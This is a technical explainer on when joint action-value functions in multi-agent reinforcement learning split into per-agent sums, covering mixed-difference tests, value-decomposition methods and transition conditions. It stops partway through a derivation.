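# Additively separable Q-values in multi-agent learning: when a joint value function is a sum of per-agent terms

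## What does it mean for a joint Q-value to be additively separable?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents in a shared environment learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The value of one agent's action generally depends on what the others do at the same moment, so a joint action-value function, or joint Q, assigns a number to every combination of the agents' actions in each situation. A joint Q is additively separable when it equals a sum of terms, one for each agent, and each term depends on that agent's action but not on the other agents' actions. The team can then find its best combination of actions by having each agent choose the action that maximizes its own term, and the number of values to learn grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of exponentially.

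### From states and actions to a joint Q

The usual model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as follows. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which every agent can see. For two robots in a warehouse, s would list the position of each robot and each parcel. All agents choose their actions at the same time. Agent i chooses aᵢ, and the list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The current state and joint action alone determine the probability of each possible next state and the rewards. With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning.

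A policy πᵢ gives the probability that agent i takes each action in each state. The agents' policies together make up the joint policy π, which is a product policy if the agents randomise independently. Each agent's objective is its expected discounted return. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead adds 8.1 to the return. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the game stops after any given step.

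The joint Q of agent i under the joint policy π is then

Qᵢ^π(s, a) = (expected reward of agent i now) + γ × (expected value of Vᵢ^π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and Vᵢ^π(s′) is the return that agent i can expect from s′ onwards if everybody follows π. A joint action that earns 2 at once and leads for certain to a state worth 10 has a Q-value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

Whether a joint Q^π is separable depends on the joint policy π as well as the game. Suppose two robots have one chance to open a door, which opens only if both press a button, and a reward of 10 lies behind it. If their joint policy is to go through the open door at the next step, pressing together is worth 9 and every other joint action is worth 0, so the joint Q is inseparable. If their joint policy is never to go through, all four joint actions are worth 0, and the joint Q is separable.

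If all agents receive the same reward, as in a team, there is a single joint Q and the index i drops out. If the rewards differ, there are n joint Qs, one per agent, and each still takes every agent's action as an argument. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the difference with agents that collect items on a grid. In the team version, every agent gets a reward of 1 whenever anyone collects an item, while in the own-reward version only the agents that took part get a reward. When rewards differ, each agent's joint Q may or may not be separable. If agent 1's joint Q is a sum, the other agents' terms form an externality, a part of agent 1's expected return that depends on their actions and that agent 1's present action cannot change.

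### Three sums that are easy to confuse

When a paper reports that a Q-function "decomposes", it may mean any of three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest is a split by reward source. Suppose the reward is a total of several rewards, r(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + … + rₙ(s, a), say one for each robot's deliveries. Then

Q^π(s, a) = Q₁^π(s, a) + … + Qₙ^π(s, a),

where Qᵢ^π is the expected discounted total of rᵢ alone. This holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and it needs no assumption about the agents. As Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, point out, such a split always exists, since one can put the whole reward into r₁ and set the rest to zero. Every part still depends on the full state and on the actions of all agents, so the split by itself makes nobody's choice simpler.

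An action-separable joint Q satisfies a real restriction:

Q^π(s, a) = f₁(s, a₁) + … + fₙ(s, aₙ).

Each term may use the whole state but only one agent's action.

An agent-separable joint Q satisfies a stronger restriction still. It presupposes that the state consists of one piece per agent, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and requires

Q^π(s, a) = f₁(s₁, a₁) + … + fₙ(sₙ, aₙ).

Every agent-separable joint Q is action-separable, but an action-separable joint Q need not be agent-separable. For example, driving to the charging dock might be worth 3 to robot 1 when the dock is free and 0 when robot 2 is standing in it. That value depends on robot 2's position but not on its next action, so the joint Q can be action-separable. It can't be agent-separable, because a term that depends only on s₁ and a₁ can't equal both 3 and 0.

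A small game shows how little the split by source achieves. Two robots must each cross a warehouse once, by a narrow corridor or a detour. A robot alone in the corridor earns 4, a robot on the detour earns 2, and if both enter the corridor they block each other and earn nothing. The game ends after one step, so the team's joint Q is the total reward.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | r₁ | r₂ | Q = r₁ + r₂ |
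|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | detour | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| detour | corridor | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| detour | detour | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The joint Q splits exactly by source, into what each robot earns, but it is not action-separable. Switching robot 1 from the detour to the corridor raises the total by 2 when robot 2 is on the detour and lowers it by 6 when robot 2 is in the corridor. If the joint Q were action-separable, the switch would change the total by the same amount in both cases, because robot 1's term f₁ would depend only on its own action.

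The parts cannot be maximised one at a time. The largest entries for r₁ and r₂ are both 4, which add up to 8, but the best achievable total is 6. If each robot heads for the joint action that is best for its own part, both enter the corridor and the team earns 0. Zohar and colleagues use the name Q-Summation Maximization for the condition that the separate maxima add up to the true maximum, and they need a further assumption about the structure of the problem to guarantee it.

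Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two kinds of sum in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their value-decomposition network (VDN) is the best-known algorithm that assumes a per-agent sum. To motivate it, they start from a reward r₁(o¹, a¹) + r₂(o², a²), where o¹ and o² are the two agents' observations, and derive an exact split by source whose two parts both depend on the full state and the joint action. They then replace each part with a function of one agent's own history and action, and write "≈" instead of "=". Albrecht and colleagues write "=" at the corresponding step, after assuming only that the common reward is a sum of per-agent parts. The corridor game meets that assumption, but its joint Q-value is not a per-agent sum, so the step is best read as a second assumption.

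### The mixed-difference test

There is an exact way to check a table of values for action-separability. Take two agents in a fixed state, any two actions a and a′ of agent 1, and any two actions b and b′ of agent 2. The mixed difference is

Q(a, b) − Q(a′, b) − Q(a, b′) + Q(a′, b′).

The mixed difference in a given state is the gain from agent 1's switch from a′ to a while agent 2 plays b, minus the gain from the same switch while agent 2 plays b′. The joint Q is action-separable in that state exactly when this difference is zero for every choice of the four actions.

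One direction of the proof is cancellation. If Q(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b), then each of f₁(a), f₁(a′), f₂(b) and f₂(b′) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the other direction, fix a reference action for each agent, a⁰ and b⁰, and set a′ = a⁰ and b′ = b⁰. A zero mixed difference then rearranges to

Q(a, b) = Q(a, b⁰) + [Q(a⁰, b) − Q(a⁰, b⁰)].

The first term on the right depends only on a and the bracketed term only on b, so they serve as f₁ and f₂. The proof uses only comparisons with the reference actions, so for two agents with m actions each, it is enough to check (m − 1)² mixed differences.

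For a two-by-two table M, the condition is that the two diagonals have equal sums, M₀₀ + M₁₁ = M₀₁ + M₁₀ (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The corridor game does not meet it, because its diagonals are 0 + 4 and 6 + 6, a mixed difference of −8. Albrecht and colleagues' example of a separable game, a table with rows 1, 5 and 5, 9, has a sum of 10 on both diagonals.

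The test works the same way for an agent with its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the mixed difference of that player's payoff is 1 − 2 = −1. In the textbook's version, the payoffs in the same order are −1, 0, −3 and −5, so the gains are 1 and 2 and the mixed difference is 2 − 1 = +1. Both games are close to separable, but neither is. Lowering the 5 to a 4 in Garrido-Merchán's version makes the payoff exactly the sum of 1 for the player's own defection and 3 for the other player's cooperation.

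If every combination of local states can occur, we can test for agent-separability in the same way, by treating each agent's local state and action, (sᵢ, aᵢ), as a single variable and checking that the mixed differences over these pairs are zero. The charging dock passes the test on actions within each state but fails this one.

With more than two agents, the requirement is that there be no interaction of any order between the agents' actions. One can write any function of n actions as a baseline value, plus a term for each single agent, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all n together, each measured from a reference joint action. The function is action-separable exactly when all the terms for pairs and larger groups are zero. Equivalently, for every pair of agents the mixed difference must vanish at every setting of the remaining agents' actions. In that case no agent's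 gain from a switch changes when somebody else acts differently. Moving the agents one by one from the reference joint action a⁰ to a then simply adds up their separate gains:

Q(a) = Q(a⁰) + Σᵢ [Q(aᵢ, a⁰₋ᵢ) − Q(a⁰)],

where a⁰₋ᵢ stands for everyone except agent i staying at the reference.

Separability requires the mixed differences to be zero at every setting of the other agents' actions. Suppose three robots earn 1 if all of them lift a beam and 0 otherwise, and let waiting be the reference action. While the third robot waits, every mixed difference between the other two is zero, and the same holds for each of the three pairs. The mixed difference is nonzero only when the third robot lifts. Checking each pair only while the remaining robot waits would therefore wrongly classify the game as separable.

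A coordination graph links the agents that interact directly, which allows a more general joint Q than a per-agent sum but a less general one than an unrestricted table. If agent 1 interacts with agents 2 and 3 but those two do not interact with each other, the joint Q takes the form Q(s, a₁, a₂) + Q(s, a₁, a₃). If the graph has no links, the joint Q is a per-agent sum.

### What a single term means

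The terms of a separable joint Q are not unique. For the textbook's table with rows 1, 5 and 5, 9, Albrecht and colleagues first write a split by hand, giving agent 1 the values 1 and 5 for its two actions and agent 2 the values 0 and 4. They then train a VDN on the same game, and it learns 0.88 and 4.88 for agent 1 and 0.12 and 4.12 for agent 2. Both splits reproduce all four entries, as would 101 and 105 for agent 1 with −100 and −96 for agent 2.

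Adding a constant cᵢ(s), which may vary by state, to each agent's term leaves the joint Q-value unchanged if the constants sum to zero across agents in each state. The terms are otherwise unique. If two sets of terms give the same total for every joint action, then changing aᵢ alone must change agent i's term by the same amount in both sets, so the two versions of that term differ by an amount that does not depend on aᵢ. For agent-separable terms, the constant for agent i may depend only on sᵢ. Such constants can sum to zero in every joint state only if each is the same in all states (again assuming that all combinations of local states occur).

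Only the gaps between actions within a term are meaningful, not the term's absolute level. In all three splits above, each agent's second action beats its first by exactly 4. This is why researchers hesitate to call the terms values. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) note in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each term is strictly speaking a utility function, because by itself it does not estimate an expected return. Sunehag and colleagues likewise don't require a term to be the action-value function of any particular reward. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the learned utilities can also serve as an estimate of how much each agent contributes to the common reward. For a separable joint Q, this is sound when comparing one agent's actions in the same state, but not when comparing agents with each other, since shifting a constant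 between terms can make either agent appear to contribute everything.

### What a sum saves

A full table for n agents with m actions each has mⁿ entries per state. A sum has m numbers per agent, or nm in all, but n − 1 of these are redundant because shifting a constant from one agent's term to another's leaves the sum unchanged. The remaining n(m − 1) + 1 free numbers are one baseline and, for each agent, the gains of m − 1 actions over a reference action. Three agents with four actions each need 10 numbers instead of 64. Ten agents with five actions each need 41 instead of 9,765,625.

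These counts are per state, and the number of states may also grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of the three agents with four actions also has five local states, there are 125 joint states.

| Form of the joint Q | Free numbers, three agents, four actions, five local states each |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 125 × 64 = 8,000 |
| Action-separable | 125 × 10 = 1,250 |
| Agent-separable | 3 × (20 − 1) + 1 = 58 |

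Action-separability removes the explosion in joint actions and leaves the explosion in joint states untouched. Agent-separability removes both.

Fewer unknowns should mean faster learning, and Zohar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear bandits, a simplified problem in which actions don't affect later rounds and rewards are linear in some observed features. They bound the regret, which is the total reward lost by not playing the best joint action from the start. For n agents with K actions each, the bound for a standard method that ignores the sum grows with the square root of Kⁿ, while theirs grows with the square root of nK. However, their learner also receives a separate noisy reward signal for each agent, so the improvement reflects both the sum and better feedback than the total reward alone would give.

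### The weaker property that many algorithms need

Much of the research on teams requires only a property weaker than additive separability. A designer usually wants each agent to pick the best action by its own term, without communication, and the team to end up at the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this property individual-global-max, or IGM, in *QTRAN*. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, which allows for ties, a joint action maximises the joint Q if and only if each agent's component maximises that agent's own term.

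A sum always has the property, and the proof takes two lines:

f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ) ≤ max f₁ + … + max fₙ for every joint action a,

with equality exactly when every aᵢ maximises its own fᵢ.

A joint Q can satisfy IGM without being additively separable. If it has a single best joint action in a state, IGM can be satisfied there by giving each agent's part of that joint action a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0, whatever the other entries of the table are. Ties can prevent this. The corridor game has two best joint actions, each with one robot in the corridor and one on the detour. For both to count as individually best, each robot's term would have to rate its two actions equally, and then the collision in the corridor would count as best too. Partial observation can also be an obstacle, because an agent whose term depends only on its own observations may lack the information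 to tell one situation from another.

An intermediate class consists of joint Q-values that combine per-agent terms monotonically, so raising one agent's term never lowers the total. Rashid and colleagues built the QMIX algorithm on this class. Four small tables illustrate the different cases.

| Joint Q (agent 1's actions are the rows) | Mixed difference | A sum? | Monotonic? | IGM possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
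| 1, 5 / 5, 9 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 / 1, 8 | 7 | no | yes | yes |
| 8, −12 / −12, 0 | 32 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 6 / 6, 4 (the corridor) | −8 | no | no | no |

The table with rows 0, 1 and 1, 8 comes from Rashid and colleagues. Each agent's second action is always better, by 1 if the other agent plays its first action and by 7 if it plays its second, so the ranking of actions stays the same while the gap between them changes. The table with rows 8, −12 and −12, 0 comes from Garrido-Merchán. There agent 2's first action is better by 20 if agent 1 plays its first action and worse by 12 if agent 1 plays its second. Because the ranking changes, no monotonic combination can reproduce the table. IGM still holds, because the single best entry, 8, is where both agents play their first action.

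IGM constrains only where the maximum lies. An action-separable joint Q also determines how much the joint value drops when an agent takes a given action instead of its best one, and this drop is the same whatever the other agents do.

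## If the rewards split into per-agent parts, do the Q-values split too?

In general they do not. In the corridor game one could still blame the reward, because robot 1's earnings depended directly on what robot 2 did. But a joint Q can be inseparable even when the reward is decomposable,

r(s, a) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + … + rₙ(sₙ, aₙ),

so that each part depends only on one agent's own state and action. The joint Q still splits by reward source, and the part that comes from agent i's rewards is

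Qᵢ^π(s, a) = rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ^π(s′).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and Vᵢ^π includes only agent i's rewards. The reward on the right involves only agent i, but P depends on the joint action. If another agent's action now changes the state in which agent i will later act, Qᵢ^π depends on that action too.

### A door with two buttons

Suppose the two robots again have one chance to open a door by pressing buttons, but only robot 1 can go through and collect the reward of 10 at the next step. Pressing earns nothing, and the door counts as part of robot 1's state. The reward then splits into per-agent parts: robot 1 gets 10 for going through an open door, and robot 2 always gets zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-value of a joint action is 9 times the probability that it opens the door, so whether the Q-values split depends on how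 the robots' button presses affect that probability.

| How the door works | Nobody presses | One robot presses | Both press | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opens only if both press | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Each press adds ½ to the chance of opening | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Each press opens it with probability ½, independently | 0 | 4.5 | 6.75 | −2.25 |
| One press is enough | 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 |

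The Q-value is a per-agent sum only for the door where each press adds one half to the probability of opening, with each press contributing 4.5. Independent presses aren't enough. If each press independently succeeds half the time, two presses open the door with probability ¾, because sometimes both succeed at once, so the second press adds only 2.25.

A short formula explains all four rows. Write Δ for the mixed difference between two agents' switches, with any other agents' actions held fixed. One step of the Bellman equation only adds terms and multiplies them by constants, so the mixed difference passes straight through it:

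ΔQ = Δr + γ Σ_{s′} ΔP(s′) V(s′).

A decomposable reward makes Δr zero, but the sum over next states can still be nonzero. When both robots must press, ΔP for the open door is 1 and the open door is worth 10, so the formula gives 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9. The sum vanishes if ΔP(s′) is zero for every next state, which additive transitions guarantee, or if the contributions of different next states cancel for the particular V, which independent transitions and local policies together guarantee.

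An agent's per-agent term can also differ from the Q-value of its own reward, as in the example of the door where each press adds one half. Robot 2 never earns anything, so Q₂^π is zero for every joint action, but its per-agent term for pressing is 4.5 because its press raises the chance that robot 1 collects. If each robot learned only from its own reward, robot 2 would have no reason to press, and the team would get only 4.5 of a possible 9.

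### The argument in the VDN paper

After splitting the joint Q-value exactly by reward source, Sunehag and colleagues explain why each part might be approximated by a function of one agent's history and action. They write that agent 1's part "could be expected to depend more strongly" on agent 1's own observations and actions than on agent 2's. If agent 1's current observation isn't enough to estimate its part, its network can keep earlier observations in its recurrent memory or receive signals from agent 2's network. In that case, they expect the approximation to be valid.

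Memory and communication can fill in facts about the state that an agent can't see. They don't fix what the other agent does at the same moment, and the joint Q has to give a value for every action the other agent might take. In the door game nothing is hidden, but robot 1's part is still 9 or 0 depending on whether robot 2 presses along with it. An agent's part of the Q-value also may not depend mostly on its own action. If we remove robot 1's button, so that the door opens whenever robot 2 presses, robot 1's part depends on robot 2's action alone. The joint Q is then a per-agent sum, with 9 for robot 2's press and 0 for robot 1. So whether the joint Q is additive doesn't depend on whether each reward source depends mostly on its own agent's action.

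Sunehag and colleagues call the additive sum their main assumption rather than proving it, and conclude that the architecture encourages a split into simpler functions "if possible". In their two-player maze tasks, agents with a value decomposition did much better than centralised or independent learners once the researchers had added refinements such as shared network weights. This is evidence that the sum was good enough for choosing actions, which it can be even if its values are inaccurate.

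### Additive transitions

Suppose the rewards are additive in the actions, r(s, a) = r₁(s, a₁) + … + rₙ(s, aₙ), where each part may use the full state. Suppose the transition probabilities are additive in the same way:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′ | s, a₁) + … + Pₙ(s′ | s, aₙ).

Take any function V of the state as the continuation value, substitute both sums into the Bellman step and collect the terms that belong to each agent:

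Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σᵢ [ rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ_{s′} Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) V(s′) ].

Each bracket depends on the full state and one agent's action, so Q is action-separable. The proof uses no property of V, which may combine the agents' situations in any way. The result therefore holds for Q^π under every joint policy, including policies that correlate the agents' choices, for the optimal Q, where V is the optimal value function, and for every intermediate estimate that a learning algorithm computes. If the agents have different rewards, the same step works for each agent's joint Q with that agent's own V, and the other agents' brackets form the externality.

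Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, impose the same "for any V" condition in a related class of games, where each payoff is a sum over pairs of players. They do so because an algorithm that improves its value estimates step by step will produce estimates that nobody can predict in advance, and a structure that held only for some of them could fail partway through.

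This condition is much older than multi-agent deep learning. Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze (1985), in *On stochastic games with additive reward and transition structure*, defined it for two players. They were looking for stochastic games that can be solved exactly in finitely many steps, which was already possible for games in which a single player controls the transitions. In their proof for zero-sum games, the payoff table in each state is the sum of a table with identical columns and a table with identical rows. Each player therefore needs to consider only one of these tables and has an optimal strategy that never randomises.

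Additive transitions do not make the Q-values additive unless the rewards are additive too. Raghavan and colleagues give a two-state zero-sum game with additive transitions in which the rewards in the first state are 0 and −1 in one row and −1 and 2 in the other. The mixed difference of these rewards is 4. Since ΔP is zero, the mixed difference of the Q-values is also 4, whatever the continuation value. Both players must randomise to play optimally, and at a discount factor of ½ the value of the game is irrational, although every number in its description is rational.

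When transitions are additive, the environment behaves as if it drew one agent at random and let that agent's action alone decide the next state. To show this, we first make all the parts Pᵢ non-negative. For each next state, we subtract from each agent's part its smallest value over that agent's actions. The subtracted amounts add up to the probability of that next state under some joint action, so their total is not negative, and we can add it back to any one agent's part. Now let λᵢ(s) be the sum of Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) over all next states. It cannot depend on aᵢ, because the probabilities must add up to 1 whatever agent i does. The weights λᵢ(s) are non-negative and sum to 1 across agents, so λᵢ(s) is the probability of drawing agent i in state s.

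For the additive door, the lottery is a fair coin that selects one of the robots, and the door opens if that robot pressed. Raghavan and colleagues use an unbiased coin to explain their example, and Park and colleagues describe the transitions in their games as random sampling among single controllers. In *Stochastic games with additive transitions*, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2007) treat each player's weight as that player's influence in a state. Turn-based games are a special case, with all the weight on the player who moves.

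The condition is restrictive because, under the lottery, switching one agent's action can move at most a share λᵢ(s) of the probability from some next states to others. With 100 agents, at least one has a weight of 0.01 or less in any given state, so its action can change the probability of any event at the next step by at most one percentage point. A hundred robots that each steer their own wheels do not meet the condition, because each fully controls its own next position.

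### Independent transitions

Robots in separate rooms fit a different condition, in which the transition probabilities are a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ).

If the reward is decomposable and every agent follows a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ), then Q^π is agent-separable. To prove it, split Q^π by reward source and follow agent i through time. Its next state comes from Pᵢ, given sᵢ and aᵢ. Its next action comes from πᵢ, given that next state, and so on for as long as the game lasts. Nobody else's state or action enters at any point, so the expected discounted total of agent i's rewards is a function Qᵢ^π(sᵢ, aᵢ), and

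Q^π(s, a) = Q₁^π(s₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ^π(sₙ, aₙ).

Here each per-agent term does match one reward source, and it is the return that agent would earn if it were the only one. *Scalable and Sample Efficient Distributed Policy Gradient Algorithms in Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2022) generalizes the proof to the case where an agent's reward may also depend on its neighbours' states and actions. Each part of the joint Q then depends on a neighbourhood instead of a single agent.

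The optimal Q separates too. Let Vᵢ\* be the optimal value function of agent i's own one-agent problem, and try V(s) = V₁\*(s₁) + … + Vₙ\*(sₙ) in the optimality equation of the whole team. When we average Vᵢ\*(sᵢ′) over the next joint state, the other agents' probabilities add up to 1 and drop out, so the right-hand side becomes

max over a of Σᵢ [ rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ Σ_{sᵢ′} Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) Vᵢ\*(sᵢ′) ].

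Each bracket contains only one agent's action, so the maximum of the sum is the sum of the separate maxima, which is V₁\*(s₁) + … + Vₙ\*(sₙ) again. With a discount factor below 1, the optimality equation has only one solution, so this sum is the team's optimal value and the brackets are the per-agent terms of the optimal Q. The maximisation allowed every agent to use the full state, so this also shows that an agent loses nothing by ignoring the other rooms.

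Finding the optimal policies by trial and error can still be difficult. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) gives agents in separate decision processes as its simplest example of an additive Q-function. It notes that if the agents observe only the total reward, running an ordinary single-agent algorithm in each process may not find the optimal joint policy.

Unlike additive transitions, independent transitions do not make Q separable for every V. For two agents, the mixed difference of the transition probabilities is a product:

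ΔP(s′) = [P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a) − P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a′)] × [P₂(s₂′ | s₂, b) − P₂(s₂′ | s₂, b′)].

This product is nonzero for some next state whenever each agent's switch changes the probabilities of its own next state. It disappears from the Q-values only if the continuation value is additive, V(s′) = V₁(s₁′) + V₂(s₂′). In that case V₁ contributes nothing, because V₁(s₁′) doesn't depend on s₂′ and the second bracket sums to 1 − 1 = 0 over all values of s₂′. V₂ contributes nothing either, because the first bracket sums to 0 over all values of s₁′.

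The proof works backward from the end of a finite game, and local policies keep V additive at each step. At the end, the continuation value is zero, which is additive. One step back, Q has the form f₁(s₁, a₁) + f₂(s₂, a₂). Averaging f₁ over a local policy leaves a function of s₁ alone, and the same holds for f₂, so V is again additive. If agent 1's policy also depends on s₂, the average of f₁ depends on both local states, and Q usually has an interaction term at the next step back.

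Suppose two robots in separate rooms can each switch on a lamp in their own room, and at the next step robot 1 can collect a reward of 10 whether or not the lamps are lit. Transitions are independent and the reward is decomposable. If robot 1's policy is to collect only when both lamps are lit, Q^π is 9 if both robots switch on their lamps and 0 otherwise. This is the same table as for the door that needs two presses, and it is not separable. Under the optimal policy, robot 1 always collects, so all four joint actions have value 9 and the joint Q is separable.

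### "Decomposable games" and their convergence theorem

Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022), in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name "decomposable games" for the cooperative games in which value-decomposition methods are valid. Later papers that build on theirs state the condition in two forms. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, who use it to tune video streams over a wireless network, combine a decomposable reward with transitions of the form

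P(s′ | s, a) = F₁(s′ | s₁, a₁) + … + Fₙ(s′ | sₙ, aₙ).

*Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) allows each part of the reward and of the transition function to depend on the full state. Its structure is the same as that of Raghavan and colleagues for any number of agents with a common reward, except that it also allows error terms.

It matters a great deal whether each agent's part of the transition function depends on its own state sᵢ or on the full state s. With own-state parts, one Bellman step gives an agent-separable Q for any continuation value, which neither additive nor independent transitions guarantee. But hardly any environment meets this assumption. Take two robots that each stand in one of two places and never move. The next state (x, y) has probability 1 if robot 1 is at x and robot 2 is at y, and probability 0 in the other three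 cases. The mixed difference of this probability over the robots' places is 1, but it would be 0 for any sum of a term in s₁ and a term in s₂. The example therefore fails the own-state definition, although it satisfies the full-state definition trivially because the actions have no effect.

An additive reward does not justify an additive split of the transitions, though Iturria-Rivera and colleagues also write that it "allows" one. The door that needs two presses has a decomposable reward, but its transition probabilities have a mixed difference of 1, so they do not split. The transition structure is a separate assumption, and the one that matters most for the joint Q.

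Dou and colleagues prove that multi-agent fitted Q-iteration converges to an optimal Q-function in decomposable games. The algorithm starts from an estimate of the joint Q. It computes a target for each state and joint action, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state, then fits a decomposed function to these targets and repeats. Dou and colleagues also derive convergence rates for estimates that are deep neural networks.

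When transitions are additive, the Bellman target is an exact per-agent sum in every round, however bad the current estimate is, because the best estimated value in the next state is just another function V(s′). Apart from sampling noise and the limits of the network, the fit is therefore exact and the algorithm is ordinary Q-iteration, in which each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring it below 1% of its starting size.

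For games outside the class, Dou and colleagues report that the estimate can still converge to the optimum if the algorithm projects it into the space of decomposable functions in every round. If that space consists of per-agent sums, as it does for VDN, "the optimum" cannot mean the true optimal Q when that Q is inseparable. For the door that needs two presses, the true Q has a mixed difference of 9, but any per-agent sum has a mixed difference of zero. The errors in the four entries must account for the difference of 9, so at least one entry is wrong by 2.25 or more. Wang, Ren and colleagues analyse how fitted sums behave in cooperative games more generally.

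Chen and colleagues loosen the definition by allowing parts that belong to groups of agents, and by adding error terms that absorb whatever the sum misses. The same Bellman step then gives one term per group. Every game satisfies the loosened definition if the errors are large enough, so the main result is a bound on how far their policy-gradient method can end up from the best policy. The bound is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and two single-agent groups, the transition error adds 360 × (number of states) × (largest error in any transition probability) to the bound. No policy in such a game can fall more than 10 short of the best one, so the bound is informative only when that largest error is below 1/(36 × number of states).

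### Local rewards and local dynamics together

Most environments fall between fully independent agents and fully coupled ones. In a factored decision process, the state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few of the current variables and actions. Zohar and colleagues assume dynamics of this kind, in which an agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of the agent and its neighbours in a graph. Even with a decomposable reward, such local dynamics generally do not give the value function an equally local structure, because an agent's neighbours' neighbours can affect its state two steps later, and the value function adds up the rewards from all steps.

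Three lamps in a row are enough to see it. At the first step each of three robots sets its own lamp on or off. After that the lamps run by themselves. Lamp 1 stays on only if lamps 1 and 2 are both on, lamp 2 stays on only if lamps 2 and 3 are both on, and lamp 3 keeps its setting. From the second step on, the team earns 1 for every step at which lamp 1 is on. Let aᵢ be 1 if robot i switches its lamp on and 0 otherwise. Lamp 1 is on at the second step if a₁ = 1, at the third step if a₁a₂ = 1, and from the fourth step on if a₁a₂a₃ = 1. With γ = 0.9 this gives

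Q(a) = 0.9 a₁ + 0.81 a₁a₂ + 7.29 a₁a₂a₃.

Each lamp depends on at most two lamps, and the reward depends on one, but 81% of the value of switching everything on comes from a three-way interaction. Zohar and colleagues therefore need a separate monotonicity assumption in addition to factored dynamics and a decomposable reward. They note that this assumption holds when the graph has no edges, as in the separate-rooms example.

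It would be wrong to conclude that the spread of influence destroys the sum. Change the rule so that at each step lamp 1 copies either its own current setting or that of lamp 2, each with probability ½, and lamp 2 does the same with itself and lamp 3. Lamp 3 still keeps its setting. The probability that a lamp is on is now a weighted average of earlier probabilities, and so the expected reward at every later step is a weighted sum of a₁, a₂ and a₃. Adding up the discounted steps gives

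Q(a) = 1.64 a₁ + 1.34 a₂ + 6.02 a₃.

The effect of robot 3's action still reaches as far down the row as before, and it has the largest weight, but no interaction appears. The interactions in the first version came from a rule that requires two lamps at once. The copying lamps' transitions are not independent, because each of the first two lamps may take on its neighbour's setting. They are not additive either, because each robot fully controls its own lamp at the first step. Their joint Q is still an exact per-agent sum, so the necessary and sufficient condition has to cover more than independent and additive transitions together.

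## What exactly must hold of the dynamics and the policy for the split to be exact?

Independent transitions and additive transitions each lead to a per-agent sum. The copying lamps satisfy neither condition, but their joint Q still splits. An exact condition must also cover the policy, since the Q-values of two robots in separate rooms can split under one policy and not under another. In *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, Chen and Peng (2025) prove a theorem that treats the environment and the policy together, for the Q^π of one fixed joint policy π when the reward is decomposable.

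### One matrix for the environment and the policy

Let zᵢ = (sᵢ, aᵢ) be agent i's own state and action, or its "pair" for short. After a joint pair z, the environment draws the next state and the policy then draws the next actions, so the next joint pair has probability

M(z′ | z) = P(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s′).

For two robots with two positions and two actions each, there are four pairs per robot and 16 joint pairs, so M has 256 entries. If the robots had nothing to do with each other, M would be a product of one transition matrix for robot 1 and one for robot 2. Chen and Peng allow any linear combination of such products:

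M(z₁′, z₂′ | z₁, z₂) = Σⱼ xⱼ Aⱼ(z₁′ | z₁) Bⱼ(z₂′ | z₂), with Σⱼ xⱼ = 1.

Each Aⱼ and Bⱼ is an ordinary transition matrix for one agent, but the weights xⱼ may be negative. Chen and Peng call the system separable if M has this form and entangled otherwise. Because a separable matrix is different from a separable Q, "unentangled" is a clearer name for such a matrix.

For two agents and a discount factor above zero, the theorem says that the system is unentangled if and only if

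Q^π(s, a) = Q₁(s₁, a₁) + Q₂(s₂, a₂)

for every choice of the per-agent rewards r₁ and r₂, where Q₁ is computed from r₁ alone and Q₂ from r₂ alone.

### Why an unentangled system splits

The joint Q always splits by reward source, so we can follow one agent's rewards at a time. With r₁ alone, repeated use of the Bellman equation gives

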